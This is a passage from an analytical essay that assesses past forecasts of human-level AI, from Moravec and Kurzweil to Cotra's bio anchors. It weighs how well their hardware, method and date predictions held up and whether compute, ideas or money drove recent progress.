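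| Moravec, 1976 | Up to 18 years too early | 10¹² operations a second; probably too low | Wrong: programs that people write | 1986, wrong |
| Moravec, 1988–1998 | Right for graphics chips, wrong for memory | 10¹³, then 10¹⁴ a second, to run a finished system | Half right: learning from data, but not animal by animal | About 2020, wrong; all human skills by 2048, open |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2005 | Right direction, too fast | About 10¹⁶ a second to run; cut to 10¹⁴ in 2024 | Mostly wrong: brain scans | 2029, open |
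| Connectionists, 1986–2006 | None | No figure for general intelligence | Right: backpropagation | None |
| Language researchers, 1985–2009 | None | None | Right about text, wrong about counting words | None |
| GPU experimenters, 2005–2012 | Right | No figure for general intelligence | Right for images | None |
| Legg, 2009 | Slightly early for supercomputers, too fast for desktops | None | Right in outline | 2025 likeliest, range 2018 to 2036, open |
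| Sutskever and Amodei, 2014–2018 | Right that training compute would outrun chip prices, but too fast | None | Right so far | None at the time |
| Cotra, 2020 | Right on prices and spending | 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP to train | Right so far | 2052, later 2040, open |

Every forecast date for machine intelligence that has passed was wrong, but the hardware forecasts look much better. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, gave a likely reason. He argued that it is probably easier to predict what a technology will do, such as how much computation a given sum will buy, than how engineers will achieve it, because economic incentives are tied to the result. Kurzweil, for example, expected carbon nanotubes to keep computing prices falling, but GPUs did so instead.

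Most of the forecasters who named a year described the wrong route to machine intelligence. Good, Legg and Cotra are exceptions, but most of the others who worked on the right route named no year. Nobody has yet been right about the arrival of human-level AI, so anyone who calls the group vindicated must mean that they were right about the hardware, the route or the general direction.

### The case for foresight

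Gwern Branwen defended Moravec in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He wrote that Moravec and other pioneers had expected computing to become cheap enough for small insect-level systems in the 2010s and for the first sub-human systems in the 2020s, and that these forecasts were holding up. This account is slightly generous to Moravec, who had put robots level with the simpler invertebrates by 1991 and expected lizard-like ones by 2010.

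But Gwern also made his own forecast that much larger language models would keep improving, and they did. GPT-3 had surprised even him, because he had thought the gains from size were already tailing off at around 100 billion parameters. He saw that models with trillions of parameters were affordable, but wrongly thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race in spending.

In his letter *Reflections on 2025* (30 December 2025), Samuel Albanie traced what he called the "Compute Theory of Everything" to Moravec's 1976 essay. Albanie, a computer vision researcher who now tests AI systems, had spent months at Oxford designing networks with clever built-in assumptions. In early 2021, a simple system beat them because it had been trained with far more computing. He reports that many senior engineers had the same shock in 2025, when AI began to do parts of their jobs.

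Albanie gives most weight to Moravec's claim, in the opening sentence of his 1998 paper, that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as researchers' hardware. Albanie concludes that AI is not approaching a plateau, because the computers due in the next few years will be far more powerful than those of 2025. He adds that people who bet against Moravec have tended to miss the big trends.

That is true of the trends but not of the dates. Researchers can get faster hardware because prices fall or because someone spends more. Moravec's dates relied on falling prices, but most of the growth in training compute since 2012 came from spending, so his sentence has held up better than the forecasts he attached to it. Albanie also retells the 1976 essay's octopus, its flight analogy and its millionfold gap, but leaves out its failed forecast of a million-dollar human-level machine by 1986.

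*The compute theory of everything* (2026), a reply to Albanie on the blog New Savanna, accepts that enough compute is necessary but argues that it is not sufficient, because language models are a limited design.

Carl Shulman's argument for compute, that it had grown far more than research labour, does not depend on Moravec's record. When a commenter questioned it in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, he conceded that if the two had always risen in step, nobody could tell which mattered more. He relied on cases where they came apart:

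- tests of old programs on new machines and of new programs on old ones, as in chess
- sudden changes in the supply of hardware, such as the arrival of programmable GPUs
- data on whether compute or labour better predicts the results of individual papers

He thought hardware tended to account for more of the progress in these cases, particularly if it also gets credit for the software that better hardware made possible. That condition matters a lot. Cheap GPUs helped researchers find the transformer, for instance, but no experiment can measure how much of the credit the GPUs deserve.

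Paul Christiano argued in the same discussion that critics of a forecasting method should compare it with an alternative. He thought that forecasts based on the brain's computing power had done relatively well. One alternative is to ask experts. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines would reach specific milestones, and Levermore (2023) checked their answers for AI Impacts. He judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Moravec had also expected too much of robots and too little of conversation, so the experts of 2016 had not obviously improved on him. Armstrong and colleagues concluded from their case studies that models are better than expert judgement, which favours forecasters who extrapolate a curve.

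### The case for luck

Yudkowsky did not dispute Moravec's price curve, but he objected to using it to predict when AGI would arrive. In his view, that depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a builder with that knowledge would need. Forecasters can graph only the first. They can use the brain to estimate how much computing evolution needed with its methods, but engineers will use different ones.

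Yudkowsky argued that operations in a brain and operations in a chip are not interchangeable. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain does a huge number of slow operations at once, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their jobs in turn, but many slow machines cannot imitate a fast one if each step needs the result of the step before. Some jobs that take the brain an enormous number of operations might therefore take few on a chip, and Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled enough builder could match a person with less computing than the brain uses.

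His best example was electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought they used computation just as differently, and that people missed this only because they knew less about computation than about energy.

The example is a good warning, but computing has a better record than energy as a guide to machine intelligence. ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, drew about 150,000 watts, as much as 7,500 brains, and could do nothing resembling thought. Researchers have repeatedly found that neural networks improve with more computing, but nobody has found that a program improves merely by using more electricity. Language models also began to show broad abilities at about the time their training compute passed Moravec's figure for a human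 lifetime. That could still be coincidence, since estimates of the brain's computing span a factor of ten thousand, and a match somewhere in a range that wide would be easy to get. Yudkowsky admitted that he was surprised by how far programs such as GPT-3 got without special engineering for each field.

His other criticism was that these forecasts follow human psychology more closely than evidence. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge cited a rule he credited to Charles Platt, that people always predict human-level AI about thirty years ahead. Vinge himself predicted that year that superhuman intelligence would be possible "within thirty years", and Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was about thirty years away.

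Among the forecasters who gave dates, the rule fits only some:

| Forecast | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| Moravec, 1976 | 1986 | 10 |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 30 |
| Legg, 2009 | 2025 | 16 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | 32 |

If Platt's rule described how people arrive at their dates, those dates would move later as the years passed. Moravec's did at first, from 1986 to about 2000 and then to between 2010 and 2030. But Kurzweil has kept 2029 since 1999, and Legg has stayed between 2025 and 2028 for about as long. Their fixed dates are some evidence against the rule, though a forecaster can also keep a date out of stubbornness.

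### Forgotten forecasts

The forecasters people still quote are a small sample of those who tried. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

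With 95 predicted dates, some will look good whatever happens. If the dates were spread evenly from 1965 to 2035, any ten-year period in that range would contain about fourteen of them, and that many people could claim to have foreseen human-level AI if it arrived then. Real predictions are not spread evenly, but a correct date is still weak evidence of skill unless the method behind it did better than other methods.

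Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) examines whether the field's past errors should change today's estimates. Muehlhauser thought people exaggerated the early hype, which he placed mainly between 1956 and 1973, when they made the common argument that AI has gone through repeated waves of hype and new predictions should therefore be discounted. He also found that most of the collected forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Such a collection can't show whether forecasters in general have done well or badly.

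Some forecasts from computing power also failed and were forgotten. Yudkowsky read *Mind Children* at twelve and began writing online about Moore's law and AI at sixteen. In 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate for an AI that would improve itself far beyond people, and he now counts that estimate among the method's failures. Selective quoting also happens within one person's record, as when Albanie quotes Moravec's essay without its date. It can also hurt the forecasters, since critics quote the failed dates and skip the hardware forecasts that came true.

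Selection is a weaker explanation for the success of the researchers who named no date. They backed neural networks for decades while most of the field worked on other approaches, and there were only a few approaches to choose from. Still, supporters of the other approaches were just as confident, and some group had to be right.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Moravec predicted when a $1,000 machine would match the human brain's computing power, but developers trained the leading systems of the 2020s on clusters that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If his date seems to fit, two errors may have cancelled out.

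Grok 4's training took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in a hundred days, or 8.6×10⁶ seconds, the cluster had to sustain

5×10²⁶ / 8.6×10⁶ ≈ 6×10¹⁹ FLOP/s,

which is about 600,000 times Moravec's 10¹⁴. At the chip prices of late 2025 that takes about $640 million of chips running at full speed, and nearer $2 billion if they reach a third of it. Moravec's single $1,000 machine would have needed about 160,000 years.

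A factor of 600,000 is about nineteen doublings. At a doubling every 1.7 years, the same run would have had to wait another 33 years, until the late 2050s, if nobody had spent more than $1,000 on the hardware. If Moravec had instead been wrong only about the budget, human-level AI could have arrived twenty years ago, because a supercomputer passed his requirement of 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005. On its own, underestimating the requirement would have made his date decades too early, and underestimating the budget would have made it decades too late.

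Some of this is unfair to Moravec. He was estimating the speed needed to run a finished mind, and that figure may still prove about right. In 1998 he also mentioned factory computers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, which would account for about half the gap, measured in factors of ten. But his argument doesn't explain why budgets rose by the necessary amount in the 2010s and 2020s.

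The two errors may be connected. The 2012 network that convinced the field ran on two gaming cards costing about $1,000 together. Cheap hardware let a student show that the method worked, and that success persuaded companies to pay for machines no student could afford. On this account, Moravec was right to watch the price of an ordinary researcher's computer, because the 2012 demonstration depended on it. He was lucky that the demonstration needed only a small fraction of a brain's computing, and that investors then paid for the rest.

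Legg's forecast is less vulnerable to this problem because he never estimated the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's is more vulnerable because hardware fell far behind the curve he had projected, and he then cut his estimate of the computing power required a hundredfold.

### Compute, ideas or money

Compute, research effort and spending have all risen steeply since 2012, so we need cases where they did not rise together to tell their effects apart. The table shows what to expect in those cases, depending on which one is the main driver of progress.

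| Situation | If compute sets the pace | If ideas set the pace | If both follow money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, new hardware | Large gains | Small gains | Large gains where someone pays |
| New method, similar computing | Small gains | Large gains | Gains where someone pays researchers |
| Chips get cheap for reasons unrelated to AI | AI improves soon after | Little change | Little change until investors arrive |
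| Investors leave | AI slows but keeps improving as prices fall | Little change while researchers stay | Compute and ideas both stall |

More compute helps only methods that can use it, and somebody has to think of those methods first. In 2010 a Swiss group set a record on handwritten digits using backpropagation much as researchers had in the 1980s. But no amount of hardware would have turned ELIZA or a table of word counts into a modern chatbot.

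The clearest recent example of a new method is having models reason at length before answering, a practice that dates from about 2024. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* credits it with much of the recent speed-up. According to that post, GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. New ideas therefore seem to have driven the recent progress. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long. The method also uses more computing each time the model runs, so its gains do not come from ideas alone.

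Graphics chips provide the best natural experiment. Gamers paid for them, and AI investors and researchers did not cause their price to fall. Within five years of Nvidia's release of CUDA in 2007, neural networks had won the main image recognition contest, while companies were still spending little on neural networks. That is hard to explain if both compute and ideas simply followed money. The period from 1960 to 1990, however, is evidence that money mattered. Chips became vastly cheaper, but AI researchers stayed near 1 MIPS because the way the field was funded kept each machine small while the number of researchers grew.

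Investors have not yet abandoned the current AI boom. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, one participant guessed that a collapse in funding would delay AGI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the data centres cheaply and keep going. Another replied that chip makers would stop building new factories, so the amount of computing added each year would stop growing. If that happened and AI kept improving at its old rate, it would be strong evidence that ideas determine the rate of progress.

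### The forecasts in 2026

Cotra's forecast poses the same puzzle on a smaller scale, because she published every input and others have now checked them. In a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander thought that she had foreseen the boom in data centres and was right to treat progress as smooth and measurable, despite her low estimate of algorithmic progress. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. The corrected version gives 2030, and Alexander left open whether the method had worked or the result was luck.

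In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky had already identified the weak point in Cotra's forecast, the assumption that better methods would halve the computing needed only every two to three years. If that rate had held in the past, he wrote, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing of DeepMind's program, which he found absurd. He also expected researchers to reach AGI by a quite different route, but Alexander replied that no such shift had occurred by 2026.

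*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* sides with Yudkowsky. A chain of five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, usually gives an answer wrong by a factor of less than five, because some errors offset others. But that works only if every guess is roughly sensible. Cotra's evolution anchor consists almost entirely of the computing done by nematodes, which has no obvious connection with how people evolved. Alexander had defended the extreme anchors by arguing that the high and low ones cancel out, but the post replies that a method that produces absurd anchors gives no reason to trust the others.

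In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, another participant suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's conclusion and that she would have adjusted other inputs to keep it respectable. The participant pointed out that she later moved her date in the same direction as general opinion and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation. The reply was that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, so she had little freedom in choosing that input.

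Alexander judged the corrected date of 2030 a good result partly because it matches current opinion. But many current forecasts extrapolate the same trends, so the match does not show that the date is right.

By his account, most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect present methods to fail. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research is at the early end. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he changed Cotra's inputs and got earlier dates, and in December 2023 he moved his median to 2030 or before. Kurzweil, Legg and Amodei also expect AGI or something like it within about a decade. Their evidence is mostly that models have improved steadily with scale and can finish longer and longer tasks. Albanie cites a rise in the length of software tasks that the best measured model completes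 half the time, from about 5 minutes in early 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, though he notes the wide margin of error.

The slower forecasters doubt that the trend will carry over to everything people do. Sutskever's forecast extends to 2045 because he thinks models generalise much worse than people. Among AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Others expect the money to run out, or think machine intelligence will have no clear date of arrival if systems are much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

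Even Yudkowsky once accepted equal odds on 2030 in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, though Astral Codex Ten notes that he was not entirely serious. Kurzweil's date is 2029. In 1993, Vinge gave a more careful forecast than his headline, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.
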